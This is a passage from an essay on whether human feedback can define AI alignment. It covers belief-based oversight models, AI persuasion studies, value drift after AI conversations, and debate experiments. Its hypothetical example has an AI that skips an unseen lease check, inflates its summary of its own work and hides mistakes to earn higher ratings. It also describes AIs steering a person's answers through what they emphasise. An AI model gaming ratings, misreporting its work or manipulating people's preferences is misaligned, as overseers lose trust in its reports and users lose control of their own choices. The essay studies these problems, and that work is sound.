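Afterwards, each participant judged 50 cases, and the researchers tested the system on 20 that it had not learned from. It predicted the participant's judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected examples and explanations but had no reflective conversation. Both figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, and the system scored 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgements scored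 59% in the first study but 79% in the second, so the conversation was more useful for respect, on which people disagreed more.

These results support the idea that reflection helps people express what they want, but the participants' views also changed during the conversation. A third of those in the first study revised their earlier judgements, and some said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well have been one. But the participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so a system that had talked them into its own definition could also have predicted their judgements well. A comparison with judgements from before the conversation would show how much people's judgements had changed, but not whether they had improved.

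### Judging what one can't see

A person with firm preferences can still give misleading feedback if she is wrong about what she is judging. In an experiment from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had succeeded and gave it positive feedback. Even someone who sees everything may be unable to judge it, as when a person reads a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

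Feedback of this kind rewards an AI for what the person believes it did. Suppose an AI has one hour left to either check the lease, which Ana won't notice, or write a more impressive summary of its work. If the summary gets the higher rating, the AI learns from training to skip the check. It might also learn to hide a mistake instead of correcting it.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for this by modelling the person's beliefs. If the AI knows she thought the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that she values grasping. Lang and colleagues had developed the idea in 2024, describing a belief as a probability for each possible sequence of events in the AI's surroundings. They showed in small theoretical examples that an AI that knew these beliefs could learn effectively from the feedback. But nobody forms beliefs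 about whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré use features instead, such as whether the AI checked the lease. In simplified notation,

value of what the AI did = Σ λ(f)·R(f)

her rating = Σ ε(f)·R(f)

where λ(f) is how far feature f is really present, ε(f) is how far she believes it is, and R(f) is how much she values it. The AI knows her ratings and her beliefs, and has to work out R.

Suppose Ana gives 4 points for checking the boiler and 6 for checking the lease. If she always believes that the AI has checked both or neither, her ratings are always 10 or 0. The AI then can't tell whether the points are 4 and 6 or 9 and 1, and if it assumed 9 and 1, it would wrongly check the boiler first when short of time. If she even once believed that it had checked only the boiler, she would give it a 4, and the AI could work out both values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears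 when a person's beliefs vary enough between occasions to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

The method handles Ana's limited knowledge by making strong assumptions that she has a fixed set of features, that she values any course of events by adding up their contributions, and that the AI knows what she believes. The first two give every course of events a number, which rules out circular preferences about what the AI does. The third makes the belief model part of the planner, since that model describes how her values turn into answers. If the AI is wrong about her beliefs, it will also be wrong about her values. Suppose she half believes that the AI checked the boiler and rates its work 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8. If the AI knows that the lease is worth 6 but thinks she fully believes it checked the boiler, it will conclude that the boiler is worth 2 instead of 4.

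We could even explain Ana's circle this way, by supposing that her beliefs about flat A depend on which flat it appears beside. But then which flat is best for her would depend on the beliefs we assume she has, and we couldn't work those out from her answers alone.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a person's beliefs exactly. They show that an approximate model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They tentatively propose building such a model by adapting a large language model, whose internal representations may contain the features people use. They haven't tested this proposal, which doesn't require exact knowledge of Ana's beliefs but assumes that the language model can represent them.

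### Answers that the asker has influenced

An AI that talks to Ana can also change her answers, and current AIs are good at this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something unrelated.

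| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

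The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims also changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

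When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them, which an assistant helping Ana would not normally have.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested an AI with the opposite instructions. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Of the participants, 150 discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone rated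 their own values on a six-point scale before and after.

Compared with the readers, those who had talked to an AI moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones such as caring for others. The three AIs had similar effects, and participants' opinions of the AI didn't predict who would move. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone answered without AI. The study shows a temporary change in what people said they valued, but it doesn't show that their decisions changed, because it didn't score which course of action they advised.

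### Why answers need rules for asking

Suppose Ana will choose flat A if the AI mainly talks about rent, and flat C if it mainly talks about daylight. In either case, the AI does what she asked if it then rents the flat she chose. A criterion that only requires the AI to follow her answer counts it as aligned in both cases, even though it can determine her answer by choosing what to talk about. The criterion therefore also has to specify how the AI may influence her before she answers.

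The obvious rules protect people less than they appear to. Forbidding recommendations isn't enough, because the AIs in Rahman and colleagues' study made none and people's stated values still changed. Requiring every statement to be true would prevent deception, but an AI could still choose which truths to mention. Letting people object when they feel misled relies on a feeling that was almost unrelated to accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' data. Limiting how much the AI may write would help more, though even an AI restricted this way was about as persuasive as a coached debater.

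The AI could instead wait and ask again later, which looks promising because both studies found that most of the influence wore off. But Ana may have to sign by Friday, and she can also forget useful information. If she forgets that the journey from A takes 40 minutes and returns to her old preference, her later answer isn't better. Using only the answers she would have given without the AI would prevent steering, but would also discard whatever she learned from the conversation.

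*Constructive Alignment* proposes to judge an AI by how it changes people's preferences over time. Among other things, the changes should rest on good evidence, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and be ones that people endorse on reflection. The last condition is hard to apply because a person who reflects after the change does so with her new values, so an AI that changed them thoroughly enough would get her endorsement. Asking her beforehand avoids this problem, but she may then reject a change that she would have been right to welcome.

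### Experiments with people

Many of these questions are empirical, and Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment researchers should study them directly. The AIs of the time could handle only simple tasks, such as video games, but the difficulties with human judgement might appear only in realistic discussions of values. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AIs, such as two people debating in front of a third. They also suspected that people would give worse answers to "Do you prefer A or B?" than to the same question asked in light of a particular argument.

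Irving and Askell worried mainly that debate might amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out her bias could reach better conclusions than she would alone, but a judge who welcomes anything that confirms her bias would reward debaters for exploiting it. They guessed that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

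Ought's experiments with film reviews followed this plan and used only people. Language models can now act as the debaters, as they did in the 2026 study with 507 human participants. The human judges in that study started out far less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, but they improved while it got worse. These results don't fit a threshold based on how much the judge knows at the start. Willingness to correct a mistake may matter more than initial accuracy.

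The questions in those experiments had known correct answers, but Ana's choice of flat does not. Researchers could still test how much the asker matters by randomly assigning similar tenants to advisers who are all honest but emphasise different things. If the tenants chose much the same flats whichever adviser they had, a criterion for alignment would not need to specify the details of the conversation. If their choices depended on the adviser, the criterion would have to specify who was asking, because "what Ana would answer" would otherwise have no definite meaning.
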